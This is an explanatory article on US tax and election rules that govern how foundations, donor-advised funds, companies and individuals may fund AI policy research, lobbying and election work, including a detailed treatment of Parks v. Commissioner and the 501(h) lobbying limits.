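# Legal limits on foundation money and the role of individual donors in AI policy

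## Who may pay for what in American policy work

In the United States, tax law and election law determine who may pay for political work. A charitable foundation may fund research on artificial intelligence (AI) and publish the results. If it lobbies Congress for an AI bill, it owes a heavy tax on what it spent, and it may not support a candidate for office. An individual may pay for research, lobbying and support for candidates. This difference now matters in AI safety, the effort to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, because some donors have concluded that safety research will change little unless the law requires companies to act on it.

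Two federal agencies apply the rules. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS) oversees tax-exempt organizations and taxes them when they do forbidden work. The Federal Election Commission (FEC) regulates contributions to candidates and political committees.

### The organizations that receive the money

Section 501(c) of the Internal Revenue Code, the federal tax statute, describes about thirty types of tax-exempt organization. Charities fall under section 501(c)(3), which covers religious, scientific and educational bodies among others, and their donors can deduct gifts from taxable income. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2025), a survey of the law written for Congress, describes the limits that come with this benefit. A charity may not make lobbying a substantial part of its activities or take part in any campaign for or against a candidate. Congress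 added the lobbying limit in 1934 and the campaign ban in 1954.

A charity is either a public charity or a private foundation. Public charities get their money from many sources. Food banks and museums are typical examples, and many AI safety research groups are also public charities. A private foundation usually has one major source of money, such as a family or a company, and most foundations make grants instead of running programs. The tax code treats every charity as a private foundation unless it fits an exception, according to the IRS's *Exempt organization types*, and most charities that qualify for an exception do so by showing that enough of their support comes from the public. *Decoding the Public Support Test*, a primer from Philanthropy Roundtable, an association of donors, counts almost 1.4 million public charities and almost 125,000 grantmaking foundations.

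Donors to a 501(c)(4) organization, or social welfare group, cannot take the charitable deduction for their gifts. The group may lobby without limit, even as its only activity, if the lobbying serves its social welfare purpose. It may also support candidates if election work is not its primary activity. Chung notes that it does not have to name its donors on its annual tax return. One example is the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which the online guide *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* lists among the groups looking for money.

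A 1983 Supreme Court case, *Regan v. Taxation With Representation of Washington*, shows the reasoning behind this split most clearly. The IRS had refused charity status to a group that planned to lobby heavily, and the group argued that the refusal violated its freedom of speech. The Court disagreed, holding that Congress had only declined to subsidize the group's speech through tax exemption and deductible gifts, not stopped it. The group could still lobby as a 501(c)(4) organization and set up a separate charity for its other work. Most rules on charitable money follow the same logic, under which a donor who takes the deduction accepts limits on how the money can be used.

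A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, usually on advertising, but may not give to candidates or coordinate its spending with them. Contributions made directly to a candidate's campaign, known as hard money, are subject to legal caps and public disclosure. Super PACs and campaigns are both political organizations, the only class with an unqualified "yes" for election advocacy in an IRS comparison chart. The University of Texas' *Tax-Exempt Organizations and Permissible Political Activities* rates access to foundation grants as open for public charities, restricted for 501(c)(4) organizations and forbidden for political organizations.

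### Where the money comes from

Individuals face the fewest rules. They can give to any of these recipients, and they can give unlimited amounts to charities, 501(c)(4) organizations and super PACs. They can claim the charitable deduction only for gifts to charities.

Private foundations hold money that donors have usually already deducted from their taxable income, and since the Tax Reform Act of 1969 they have faced restrictions that public charities do not. *The 1969 Private Foundation Law* (Troyer, 2000), a history by a tax lawyer who testified at the hearings, traces the Act mainly to financial abuses. A 1965 Treasury report had found a minority of foundations doing business with insiders, not spending their income or keeping family businesses under family control. The political restrictions came late, after one congressman complained that an opponent had campaigned at churches and given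 them foundation checks, and after members questioned the Ford Foundation about a grant that paid for voter registration in Black areas of Cleveland during a close mayoral race.

A donor-advised fund is an account at a public charity. The donor takes the tax deduction when paying money in and later recommends where it should go, but the charity, called the sponsoring organization, owns and controls the account. Under the United States Code's *Donor Advised Funds* (2023), the sponsor owes a 20 percent tax on any grant from the account to an individual. The same tax applies to a grant to an organization outside the ordinary public charities if the purpose is not charitable, or if the sponsor does not exercise expenditure responsibility, a set of checks and reports on how the recipient uses the money. Grants to ordinary public charities are exempt. A sponsor may therefore pay for charitable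 work at a 501(c)(4) organization if it exercises expenditure responsibility. When a sponsor refuses all such grants, donors often miss that this is the sponsor's own policy and not a requirement of the statute.

Companies face fewer limits than foundations. A company may lobby with its own funds and give unlimited amounts to a 501(c)(4) organization. It may also give unlimited amounts to a super PAC, unless it is a federal contractor, national bank or federally chartered corporation, according to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute to a nonconnected PAC*. It may not give treasury money to a federal candidate, but a PAC it sets up may contribute to one.

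Money can pass through several of these organizations in turn. Anthropic, the AI company that makes the Claude models, gave $20 million to Public First Action, a 501(c)(4) organization that campaigns for AI safeguards. According to Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them*, Public First Action sends money to three PACs, one nonpartisan, one Democratic and one Republican. Anthropic gave its money on the condition that none of it be used to influence federal elections, so the PACs need other funding. The article objects that although super PACs must name their donors, the people who fund a 501(c)(4) donor can stay anonymous.

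### Four kinds of work

Money from any source may fund research and education. A charity may produce nonpartisan analysis, such as a public study of how well AI developers test their models for dangerous abilities, and a foundation may pay for that study outright. A charity may also discuss broad social problems, as long as it does not address specific legislation.

Tax law defines lobbying more narrowly than everyday speech does. Contact with executive agencies counts only when it concerns legislation, so an advocate who asks the Commerce Department to tighten export controls on AI chips is not lobbying in the tax sense. Chung lists work on regulations and executive action among the activities that generally fall outside the definition, which leaves considerable room to use charitable money to influence policy. If the same advocate asks those officials to help pass a chip bill, the exemption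 no longer applies. Senate confirmations also appear to count as legislation, so a campaign to persuade senators to reject a nominee for an AI post would probably be lobbying.

Lobbying means expressing a view on specific legislation, either to lawmakers or to the public with a call to action. Calling Senate offices to ask for votes on a bill that would make AI developers report safety incidents is direct lobbying. An advertisement that asks viewers to call their senators about the bill is grassroots lobbying. Legislation includes state bills, local ordinances and ballot initiatives as well as acts of Congress. The boundary of lobbying is less clear than this definition suggests. In 1972 a federal appeals court treated a religious group's articles as lobbying because they urged the public to react to general policy positions, even where they named no bill.

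Public charities may do a limited amount of lobbying. Private foundations, which exist to give money away, must pay an excise tax on whatever they spend on lobbying. The IRS's *Lobbying activity of section 501(c)(3) private foundations* says the tax "generally acts as a lobbying prohibition."

Election work means helping or hurting a candidate. One example from the AI industry is Leading the Future, a political operation with affiliated super PACs. Its donors include OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Transformer's *Anthropic's donations can't be used to influence elections*. A charity could not donate to it, because tax law bars charities from election work. The IRS's *Restriction of political campaign intervention by Section 501(c)(3) tax-exempt organizations* describes this ban as absolute and applies it to both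 public charities and private foundations. Under election law, incorporated charities are also among the corporations that may not give to federal candidates, according to the FEC's *Who can and can't contribute*.

Charities may still do neutral election work, such as holding candidate forums and voter registration drives. But a voter guide can count as biased if it rates the candidates, even on nonpartisan criteria, or if it covers only the issues its publisher cares about. An AI safety charity that graded candidates on their AI policies would therefore put its tax exemption at serious risk. Foundations face tighter limits because section 4945 of the tax code, as reproduced by Missouri Southern State University, also taxes their spending on voter registration drives, with one exception.

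The table below shows which of the four activities each source of money may fund. It divides election work by recipient because the rules for super PACs and campaigns differ so much.

| Source of money | Research and education | Regulations and executive action | Lobbying on a bill | Elections: super PAC | Elections: candidate's campaign |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Limited: capped in size |
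| Private foundation | Allowed | Allowed | Barred in effect, by the excise tax | Barred | Barred |
| Donor-advised fund | Allowed | Allowed | Limited: through public charities, within their own limits | Barred | Barred |
| Company | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed, with exceptions such as federal contractors | Barred, except through a company PAC |

The entries describe money given for the activity itself. Under certain conditions, a foundation may still give general support to a public charity that does some lobbying, so foundation money can reach a group that lobbies even where the entry is "barred in effect".

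These American rules matter to AI policy well beyond the United States. OpenAI and Anthropic are American companies, so Congress, federal agencies and state legislatures can bind them more directly than most other governments can. But people in many countries worry about AI, and the FEC's *Foreign nationals* explains that foreign nationals, a term that excludes lawful permanent residents, may not spend money, directly or indirectly, on any federal, state or local election. A donor in London who holds only a British passport can fund AI research at an American charity but cannot give to a super PAC, even though a race for Congress may affect AI policy in Britain.

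### The claim about individual donors

Foundations and charitable accounts, such as donor-advised funds, hold most of the money for AI safety, and the law keeps that money out of elections and most lobbying. Some donors and advisers conclude that individuals should fund this political work, because their money does more good there than in research, which foundations can already fund. One reader who replied to *AI policy 501(c)(4) recommendations for individual donors* accepted that individuals generally do better to give to 501(c)(4) organizations than to charities, but complained that it was hard to tell which groups most needed the money or were any good at advocacy.

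The claim depends on counterfactual value, the difference a gift makes compared with what would have happened without it. Suppose a donor gives $100,000 to a research charity that a foundation would otherwise have funded in full. The charity ends up no richer, but the foundation has $100,000 left for its next-best grant, so the counterfactual value of the gift is whatever that grant achieves. If the donor instead gives $100,000 to a lobbying group that no other funder would have supported, the group's budget grows by the full $100,000, but the gift is better only if the lobbying accomplishes more than the foundation's next grant would have.

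Some limits on foundation money that look like law are funders' own policies, which they can change without an act of Congress. If a large foundation or donor-advised fund sponsor began making grants that the law already allowed, gifts from the individuals who had been filling that gap would matter less. Companies can also give money where foundations cannot. Matching Anthropic's $20 million would take two hundred donors giving $100,000 each.

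## Why private foundations do not lobby

No law forbids a private foundation to lobby, but the excise tax in section 4945 of the tax code makes lobbying very expensive. The U.S. Code's *Taxes on taxable expenditures* applies the same taxes to election work and voter registration drives, some grants to individuals, grants made without expenditure responsibility to groups that are not public charities, and any spending that does not serve a charitable purpose such as education or science. The last rule is a catch-all that the IRS can use against a political advertisement that falls outside the definition of lobbying, as it did in the leading court case.

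### What the tax costs

A foundation owes a tax of 20 percent on whatever it spends on lobbying. A manager of the foundation (an officer, director or trustee) who agreed to the spending while knowing it was taxable owes another 5 percent, up to $10,000 for each expenditure. The foundation must then correct the expenditure, which mainly means getting the money back. If it does not, it owes an additional tax of 100 percent, and any manager who refused to agree to the correction owes 50 percent, up to $20,000. These are the current IRS figures. Congress doubled the two initial rates and both caps in 2006.

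Suppose a foundation spends $1 million on advertisements that urge viewers to call their senators about an AI bill, and one director knowingly approves.

| | Foundation recovers the full $1 million | Foundation and director refuse to correct |
|---|---|---|
| Net spending on advertisements | $0 | $1,000,000 |
| Initial tax on the foundation | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| Additional tax on the foundation | $0 | $1,000,000 |
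| Total cost to the foundation | $200,000 | $2,200,000 |
| Taxes on the director | $10,000 | $30,000 |

A television station will not refund advertisements it has already run, so the money usually has to come from someone else. In the leading case, the IRS proposed that the manager repay the foundation himself. The director in this example would then lose $1,010,000, including the full cost of the campaign. The director could have bought the same advertisements with personal money and owed no excise tax.

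A foundation can dispute the tax in court, lose, and still avoid the 100 percent tax by correcting the expenditure before the IRS may collect. It can avoid even the 20 percent tax if it had reasonable cause for its mistake and corrected it in time, according to the IRS's *Taxes on Taxable Expenditures*. The 100 percent tax therefore falls mainly on foundations that refuse to undo what they did. Even a very rich foundation willing to pay the tax to influence an important bill could not lobby on a large scale for long, because the bar on substantial lobbying by charities also covers foundations, according to the IRS.

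In *Parks v. Commissioner*, a United States Tax Court opinion, Gale (2015) explains why Congress chose a tax. Before 1969, the main penalty for a charity that broke the rules was losing its tax exemption. Congress thought this did little to deter foundations and was often out of proportion to the offense. The House wanted a flat tax of 100 percent on the foundation and 50 percent on the manager, but the Senate's two-stage version became law. Congress left out public charities because it expected public scrutiny and their need for public support to keep them honest.

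### The elements of lobbying

Because these taxes are so high, a foundation needs to know exactly what counts as lobbying. The Treasury uses nearly the same definitions for foundations as for public charities that make the 501(h) election, a choice to have their lobbying measured against fixed dollar limits.

A communication is direct lobbying if it is addressed to a legislator or legislative employee, refers to specific legislation, and expresses a view on it. If it is addressed to an executive official who may help shape the legislation, its principal purpose must also be to influence that legislation. Grassroots lobbying is addressed to the public and must also include a call to action. A proposal can be specific legislation before anyone introduces it. For example, a newsletter that praises another state's law and urges readers to ask their own legislators for a similar one is grassroots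 lobbying, even if no such bill exists in the readers' state.

The call to action is where most of the room lies. The federal regulation, in eCFR's *Lobbying expenditures, direct lobbying communications, and grass roots lobbying communications*, recognizes four forms:

- telling people to contact a legislator, or an official who may help shape the legislation
- giving a legislator's address or telephone number
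- supplying a petition, postcard or similar material to send
- identifying legislators who will vote on the bill as opposed, undecided, the reader's own representative or members of the committee considering it

Naming a bill's sponsor just to identify the bill does not count. A foundation can therefore publish an article saying Congress should pass a particular AI bill, and the article is not grassroots lobbying if it contains none of these four things. A stricter rule applies to some paid mass-media advertisements about highly publicized legislation, which count as grassroots lobbying unless the organization can show otherwise.

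Voters decide ballot measures, so the regulation treats voters as the legislators. A message to voters about a measure is therefore direct lobbying, even without a call to action. For a measure that reaches the ballot by petition, this rule applies from the day the petition first circulates.

### The exceptions

The exception for nonpartisan analysis, study or research is the most useful one for policy work. Despite the name, the analysis may take a side, but it must present the facts fully and fairly enough for readers to reach their own conclusions. The foundation must not distribute it only to people on one side of the issue. The analysis also may not directly encourage readers to act, which rules out the first three calls to action above but not the fourth.

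The Code of Federal Regulations' *Propaganda influencing legislation* (2012) illustrates the exception with hypothetical examples about pesticides. A report that weighs the benefits and harms of pesticides can qualify even if it concludes that the harms are greater and that legislators should act promptly. A "fact sheet" that supports pending bills and leaves out the contrary experiments does not qualify. A foundation may broadcast one television program for a pesticide bill and another against it, but it loses the exception if it schedules the favorable program for 8 p.m. on a Thursday and the opposing one for 7 a.m. on a Sunday.

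Private foundations can discuss broad social problems even while legislators are considering bills about them. The IRS's *Taxable expenditures* gives pollution and population growth as examples of such problems. A foundation could pay for a documentary about AI and unemployment during a congressional debate on the subject, if the film did not discuss the bills themselves or urge viewers to contact Congress.

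A foundation may give technical advice to a legislature, committee or other government body that asks for it in writing. The advice can be one-sided, and it can include an opinion on a bill if the body asks for one or if the opinion bears directly on what the body asked. The request must come from the body itself, so a phone call from a senator's aide or a signed letter from the senator does not qualify. The answer must be available to all the body's members.

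The self-defense exception lets a foundation lobby on legislation that might affect its own existence, powers, duties, tax exemption or ability to receive deductible gifts. In one of the regulation's examples, a foundation that does research under contract for a state asks legislators to continue the program. The exception does not apply, because the decision affects only the foundation's future activities. The same would apply to a foundation doing AI research for a state government.

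### Policy work that is not lobbying

Foundations do not need any of these exceptions to work on regulations or executive action, or to try to influence a court's decision, according to an overview by the law firm Adler & Colvin. A foundation may file comments on a proposed export-control rule, argue for a change to an executive order on AI, or tell an agency which safety tests to require before it buys an AI system.

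This freedom covers work closely tied to legislation. In an example from the eCFR, a state passes a law to license day care providers, and a week later an organization sends the responsible agency a letter with detailed proposed rules. The letter is not lobbying, because the legislature has already passed the law. If Congress passed a law that required AI companies to report safety incidents, a foundation could pay experts to draft the agency's definition of an incident, and that definition might matter as much as the statute. Even a letter to a member of Congress can fall outside the definition of direct lobbying, as in another example where an organization asks a congresswoman to write to an agency about its proposed regulations.

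Much AI policy in the United States consists of executive decisions, such as export controls. A foundation that declines to comment on export controls because "foundations can't lobby" is choosing a restriction that the law does not impose.

### Five communications about one bill

Suppose a Senate committee is considering a bill to make AI developers report serious safety incidents. A foundation pays for each of the following itself.

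| Communication | Lobbying? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A public study that estimates the bill's costs and benefits and takes no position | No | It reflects no view on the bill |
| A public study that presents the evidence on both sides, concludes that the bill should pass, and names two undecided senators on the committee | No | Naming the senators is a call to action, but not a direct one, so the exception for nonpartisan analysis still applies |
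| A magazine article that praises the bill and mentions no legislators | No | It contains no call to action |
| An unrequested memo to the committee's staff that gives only the arguments in favor | Yes, direct | It gives legislative employees a view on a specific bill, and no exception fits |
| A 30-second television advertisement that supports the bill and shows a senator's telephone number | Yes, grassroots | The telephone number is a call to action |

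Small changes would reverse several of these results. The study that names the undecided senators would become lobbying if it included a call for readers to write to them. If the foundation sent the magazine article to Senate offices to win support for the bill, that would be direct lobbying, which does not require a call to action. The memo would not count as lobbying if the committee had made a written request for the foundation's views and every member could see the answer.

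Using a study for lobbying can also make the research itself taxable. Suppose a foundation commissions a balanced report mainly for use in a lobbying campaign and, without distributing it first, mails it to 10,000 people with a letter urging them to call Congress. The foundation owes tax on the cost of the research as well as the mailing, but only on research costs it paid in the six months before the mailing. If it first sends the report to universities and newspapers, as research groups normally do, it owes tax only on the letter and the mailing.

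### Parks v. Commissioner

Courts rarely examine foundation communications line by line, and *Parks v. Commissioner* is the main case in which one did. Loren Parks, a conservative businessman, was the only contributor to the Parks Foundation and ran it with two of his sons. Between 1997 and 2000, the foundation spent $639,073 on ten short radio messages in Oregon, through an agency that produced political advertisements. Nine ran in the weeks or months before a vote on state ballot measures. Only two named a measure on the coming ballot, a proposal to set minimum sentences for certain crimes.

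The foundation argued that a message could not "refer to" a ballot measure without naming it. Gale disagreed, holding that a message also refers to a measure if it contains terms widely used in connection with the measure or describes its content or effect. One advertisement attacked Oregon's governor and attorney general for closing a prison work program, shortly before a vote on a measure that would help restore such programs. Two others complained about "administrative rules" and promised that listeners would soon hear more about them. A measure on the ballot a few weeks later would have given the legislature power to review those rules. All three advertisements were direct lobbying unless an exception applied.

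The foundation also argued that its advertisements were educational and therefore counted as nonpartisan analysis. The court tested this claim against four warning signs from a 1986 IRS procedure: opinions without factual support, distorted facts, inflammatory language that appeals to emotion over evidence, and a presentation that ignores what the audience knows. Most of the advertisements failed the test. The two that named the sentencing measure implied that it would cost little, although the official estimate for new prisons alone was $470 million by 2006.

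One of the two advertisements from 2000 claimed that state government had grown nearly three times faster than personal income, and said voters would "soon be asked" whether to slow it down. The court found that the advertisement clearly referred to a spending-limit measure and reflected a view on it. But the court also found it educational, because it gave figures and the IRS's only evidence that they were misleading was a newspaper article. The court refused to require the foundation to present its opponents' arguments, and the foundation owed no tax on the advertisement.

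The follow-up advertisement repeated the growth claim without saying that voters would soon be asked about it, and the court decided that it was not lobbying. The foundation still owed tax on it, because the court concluded that it was not educational and the foundation had offered no other charitable purpose for it. The advertisement described a state lawsuit against the foundation as retaliation for the earlier broadcast, without mentioning that the state had been investigating the foundation's advertisements for more than two years, and it compared the state's conduct to Richard Nixon's. Foundations that study only the definition of lobbying can miss that a crude attack on an AI company or a senator could be taxable even if it mentioned no bill.

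Parks and his foundation also invoked the First Amendment, citing recent Supreme Court decisions that struck down limits on corporate political spending. Gale relied on *Regan*, the 1983 case in which the Supreme Court held that Congress need not subsidize a charity's lobbying. Parks could have set up a 501(c)(4) organization and paid for the advertisements with money he had not deducted. Gale conceded that *Citizens United*, the 2010 decision that freed corporations to spend on elections, casts some doubt on this part of the reasoning, but held that only the Supreme Court could overrule its own precedent. The constitutional argument is therefore weak for now, though the Supreme Court might revisit it.

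The IRS had sought about $703,000 from the foundation and $52,000 from Parks, at the lower rates in force before 2006. The court upheld these taxes except for the part for the one educational advertisement. More than $639,000 of the total was the 100 percent tax, which applied because Parks had refused to correct the spending. A manager who relies on a reasoned written legal opinion normally escapes the tax, but Parks did not qualify. His lawyer's notes on the early scripts did little more than approve them. In one, the lawyer wrote that a script came close to endorsing a measure but did not go "too far". A later letter explained the law adequately, but Parks ignored its advice to keep to the facts.

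On appeal, in *Parks Foundation v. Commissioner of Internal Revenue* (2017), a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel upheld the decision because the advertisements were not educational, and declined to consider whether they were also lobbying. The ruling is unpublished and sets no precedent. Judge Bybee, a member of the panel, called the case easy but questioned whether the IRS's four warning signs suit individual advertisements, since the IRS designed them to judge whether a whole organization qualifies for tax exemption.

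Alliance for Justice's *Parks Case Pauses with Unresolved Questions* points out that the Tax Court's broad reading of "refers to" therefore still stands. The group, which advises nonprofits on advocacy, had joined the Council on Foundations in asking the appeals court to reject that reading. Both groups feared that foundations could owe tax for commenting on public issues near an election, even if they named no measure and told nobody how to vote. *Firm Cites Concerns With Holding on Political Ad Expenditure Tax* (2016), a letter in Tax Notes, warned that the decision could also greatly weaken the exception for nonpartisan analysis. That warning looks exaggerated, since the court applied the exception to a one-sided radio advertisement because of a few statistics.

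The concern about "refers to" is more serious, but mostly for ballot measures. A message to the public about a bill in Congress is grassroots lobbying only if it includes a call to action, even if a court reads "refers to" broadly. With a state ballot initiative on AI, a foundation could be lobbying without a call to action. From the day the petition began to circulate, a foundation that described the proposal to voters and hinted at a view would be lobbying, unless it had the facts to support what it said.

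## How foundation money can still reach groups that lobby

Many groups that foundations fund also lobby. A foundation owes the excise tax on a grant only if the grant legally counts as payment for lobbying, which depends on what the foundation and the recipient agreed and on whether the recipient is a public charity or a 501(c)(4) organization.

### General support for a public charity

A general support grant lets the recipient spend the money on any part of its work. A foundation that gives one to a public charity owes no tax on the charity's lobbying, as long as the foundation did not earmark the grant for lobbying. Under the Code of Federal Regulations, a foundation earmarks a grant when it agrees with the recipient, orally or in writing, that the money will be used for a specific purpose. In one of the regulation's examples, a charity tells a foundation that a small part of its work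 is lobbying the state legislature on mental health law. The foundation owes no tax if it then makes a general support grant and the charity later spends the money on that lobbying.

A foundation can know that a charity lobbies, and can prefer charities that lobby well, without owing tax. Unlike with a grant for a single project, it also does not have to keep its grant below the charity's non-lobbying budget.

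The foundation usually keeps this protection even if the charity lobbies so much that it loses its tax exemption. The charity must have held an IRS letter confirming its status, and the foundation must not have known that the IRS was withdrawing that status. The foundation also must not control the charity. It has control if it and its insiders can together cause or prevent the charity's action on legislation. If a donor's foundation funds a new AI policy charity and the donor also fills most of the charity's board seats, the foundation would probably fail this condition.

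Many grant agreements go further than the law requires and forbid the charity to lobby with the money. Adler & Colvin distinguish this clause from a statement that the foundation has not earmarked the grant for lobbying. Such a statement leaves the charity free to lobby with the money, and for a grant to a public charity it is often enough to meet the legal requirements. The difference matters most to a charity that gets nearly all its money from foundations. If all of them forbid lobbying, the charity cannot lobby at all, even though tax law might allow it to spend several hundred thousand dollars a year on lobbying.

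### Grants for a single project

Foundations often prefer to fund a particular project, such as a program on AI incident reporting that includes research, public events and some lobbying. A project grant to a public charity must not be earmarked for lobbying or exceed what the charity has budgeted for the project's non-lobbying activities that year.

Suppose the project costs $500,000 and the charity plans to spend $100,000 of that on lobbying. The non-lobbying budget is $400,000.

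| Foundation's grant | Taxable part | Initial tax on the foundation |
|---|---|---|
| $250,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $400,000 | $0 | $0 |
| $450,000 | $50,000 | $10,000 |
| $500,000 | $100,000 | $20,000 |

The limit applies separately to each foundation's grants to the project in a single year. Two foundations could therefore give $250,000 each and cover the whole budget, including the lobbying, and neither would owe tax.

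A foundation may rely on the charity's own budget, or on a statement signed by one of the charity's officers, unless the foundation has reason to doubt the figures. In one example, a university receives a grant for pesticide research and budgets nothing for lobbying. It later spends part of the grant to send someone to testify in Congress on a bill, but the foundation owes no tax.

A foundation can rely on a charity's budget only until it has reason to doubt it. In another example, a foundation promises $40,000 a year for three years to a project with an annual budget of $100,000, half of it for lobbying. The charity spends $90,000 on lobbying in the first year. The first payment is not taxable, because the foundation had no reason to doubt the budget when it paid. If the foundation learns of the overspending but makes the second payment anyway, and the charity again spends $90,000 on lobbying,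 $30,000 of that payment is taxable.

Instructions can make a grant taxable even when its size is acceptable. If a foundation gives $150,000 to a charity's project with a non-lobbying budget of $180,000 but directs the charity to hire a particular person to do $20,000 of lobbying, the foundation owes tax on the $20,000.

Some grants closer to the legislative process are also safe:

- A foundation may offer money on the condition that the recipient gets a matching appropriation from a government body. It could promise $5 million to a state university's AI safety center if the legislature provides the same amount, which would give the university a strong reason to ask for it.
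- Some messages about legislation from a charity to its own members do not count as lobbying if the charity has made the 501(h) election. A foundation may earmark a grant for those messages.
- A charity may use a foundation-funded study in its later lobbying. According to the IRS's *Taxable Expenditures of Private Foundations* (1999), an older staff manual, the foundation owes tax only if it made the grant primarily for lobbying, or knew or should have known that the charity would use it that way.

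### How much a public charity may lobby

These rules protect the foundation, but the charity has its own lobbying limit. Congress created the 501(h) election in 1976 because charities disliked the vague older rule that lobbying must not be a "substantial part" of their activities. A charity makes the election by filing the short Form 5768 at any time during the tax year in which it wants the new limits to begin.

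The limit depends on the charity's exempt purpose expenditures. As the Minnesota Council of Nonprofits' *Nonprofit Lobbying and the 501(h) Election* explains, these are all its payments in a year except investment management, unrelated business costs and some fundraising costs. The charity may spend on lobbying:

- 20 percent of the first $500,000
- 15 percent of the next $500,000
- 10 percent of the next $500,000
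- 5 percent of everything above $1.5 million, up to a total limit of $1 million

A charity may spend no more than a quarter of its total lobbying limit on grassroots lobbying, according to Political Law Briefing (2026). For a charity that spends $5 million a year, the bands allow $100,000, $75,000, $50,000 and $175,000, which add up to $400,000. It could spend all of that on direct lobbying, but only $100,000 on advertisements that ask people to call Congress.

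| Annual spending | Lobbying limit | Share of spending | Grassroots limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | $100,000 | 20% | $25,000 |
| $1.5 million | $225,000 | 15% | $56,250 |
| $5 million | $400,000 | 8% | $100,000 |
| $17 million | $1 million | 5.9% | $250,000 |
| $50 million | $1 million | 2% | $250,000 |

The cap takes effect at $17 million. The first three bands allow $225,000, and 5 percent of the $15.5 million above them adds $775,000, for a total of $1 million. A charity's lobbying limit does not rise if it grows beyond that size.

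A charity that goes over the limit must pay a tax but rarely loses its exemption. Under the IRS's *Measuring lobbying activity*, the tax is 25 percent of the excess, so a charity with a $5 million budget that spent $500,000 on lobbying would be $100,000 over its limit and owe $25,000. It risks its exemption only if it lobbies too much over a four-year period.

Charities that do not make the election remain under the substantial part test. The IRS looks at all the circumstances, including money spent and the time of both paid staff and volunteers. A charity can lose its exemption for one year of excessive lobbying. If it does, it also owes 5 percent of that year's lobbying spending, and managers who knew the loss was likely can owe another 5 percent.

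No official percentage defines "substantial". MultiState, a government relations firm, reports that advisers generally read the court decisions as allowing a little under 5 percent of a charity's activities. On that reading, a $5 million charity could spend about $250,000 on lobbying, which is $150,000 less than the election allows. The two limits are equal for a $20 million charity, where 5 percent matches the election's $1 million cap. A $50 million charity could spend up to $2.5 million under the vague test, which may explain why, as the law firm Morgan Lewis observes, some larger organizations prefer it. But they are relying on an informal figure, and they could lose their exemption if they misjudge the limit.

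For most AI policy charities, which are much smaller than that, the election is clearly better. Under the election, unpaid work also doesn't count as lobbying spending. If a computer scientist volunteers for a week to persuade senators to support an AI bill, the charity counts only what it spent on the effort, such as travel or staff time.

### Grants to 501(c)(4) organizations

A foundation may fund a 501(c)(4) organization, but Adler & Colvin's *Expenditure Responsibility* explains that a grant to an organization with non-charitable activities must pay for specific charitable projects or programs. A foundation could pay such a group to study how often AI systems cause serious accidents, even if the group spends most of its other money on lobbying, but it could not give the group general support.

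The foundation must also exercise expenditure responsibility. For a $300,000 grant to study AI accidents, it would take these steps:

1. **Inquiry.** The foundation looks into the group's history, managers and practices until a reasonable person would trust it to use the money properly. Finding something unfavorable does not automatically rule out the grant.
2. **Written agreement.** An officer of the group signs a promise to spend the money only on the study, repay anything it spends otherwise, keep records and send annual reports. The group also promises not to use the money for lobbying, elections or voter registration drives.
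3. **Separate fund.** The group keeps the $300,000 apart from its other money until it has spent it, a requirement in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Expenditures for noncharitable purposes* (2012). Adler & Colvin treat separate accounting as an alternative to a separate bank account.
4. **Reports.** The group reports each year on its spending and progress, and the foundation lists the grant on its own tax return.

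If the group spends some of the money on lobbying anyway, the foundation can still avoid the tax. It must take reasonable steps to recover the money, which may include going to court, and stop further payments until the group gives assurances and takes extra precautions against a repeat.

Adler & Colvin consider all this "not particularly difficult", since many foundations already do most of it for ordinary grants. But the IRS insists on the paperwork. In 1989 the Tax Court held that the Mannheimer Charitable Trust had made taxable expenditures when it gave money to two other foundations, because its documents lacked the required commitments. Adler & Colvin note that the trust's actual oversight had been sufficient. The IRS's *IRC Section 4945(h)* describes another foundation that left a grant off its tax return. The IRS treated the grant as taxable even though the foundation added it in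 an amended return after the deadline.

The rules on expenditure responsibility may soon become lighter. The Treasury's 2025–2026 plan for new guidance lists regulations on the subject under deregulation and burden reduction, according to the Nonprofit Law Blog's *Treasury and IRS 2025-2026 Priority Guidance Plan*. ArentFox Schiff's *IRS and Treasury Release 2025-2026 Guidance Plan* says the previous year's plan did not include the subject. New regulations could simplify the reports, but they could not let foundations pay for lobbying, because the tax on that spending is in the statute.

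A grant for charitable work can still help a group lobby indirectly. If the group had planned to spend $300,000 of its own money on the accident study, the grant frees that money for lobbying. If the group would not have done the study otherwise, the grant pays for the study and adds nothing to the lobbying budget. Foundations cannot arrange for a group to lobby with the freed money, because the IRS could treat a grant made on that understanding as payment for lobbying.

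### Grants from donor-advised funds

Donor-advised funds have slightly more freedom than private foundations, because section 4945 does not cover them and the separate tax on their grants does not apply to grants to ordinary public charities. A donor can therefore recommend general support for a charity that lobbies, and the sponsor does not need to compare a project grant with the project's non-lobbying budget. But the sponsor is a public charity with its own lobbying limit, so it has good reason to refuse a grant that the donor wants to earmark for lobbying.

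The rules for grants to a 501(c)(4) organization are much the same as they are for a private foundation. If a grant breaks the rules, the sponsor owes a 20 percent tax, and a manager who knowingly approved the grant owes another 5 percent.

In November 2023 the Treasury and the IRS proposed regulations that would treat lobbying as a non-charitable purpose for grants from donor-advised funds. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Proposed IRS Regulations of Donor-Advised Funds Fall Short, Critics Say* described the proposal as a ban on using these grants to support lobbying, and noted that it gave sponsors no way to track such use. The United Philanthropy Forum's *Comments to Notice of Proposed Rulemaking, REG–142338–07* (2024), a letter from a network of funders' associations, raised the concern that sponsors would have to trace how charities spent their grants. It asked the Treasury to drop the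 rule or limit it to lobbying that a donor-advised fund pays for directly.

These readings go further than the proposal, which keeps the exemption for grants to ordinary public charities. The new language would therefore mainly affect payments made directly for lobbying and grants to other recipients, such as 501(c)(4) organizations. Sponsors' payments for lobbying at 501(c)(4) organizations are already taxed. The proposal would also treat a planned series of grants as one grant, so a donor would probably gain nothing by arranging for a charity to pass money to a 501(c)(4) organization for lobbying.

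The proposal was not yet final in May 2026, according to the Council on Foundations' *Proposed Rule*, though the Treasury's current plan includes finalizing it. Until it is final, sponsors may rely on the proposal but do not have to follow it. A sponsor that refuses to fund any charity that lobbies is following its own policy.

### Why advocacy groups come in pairs

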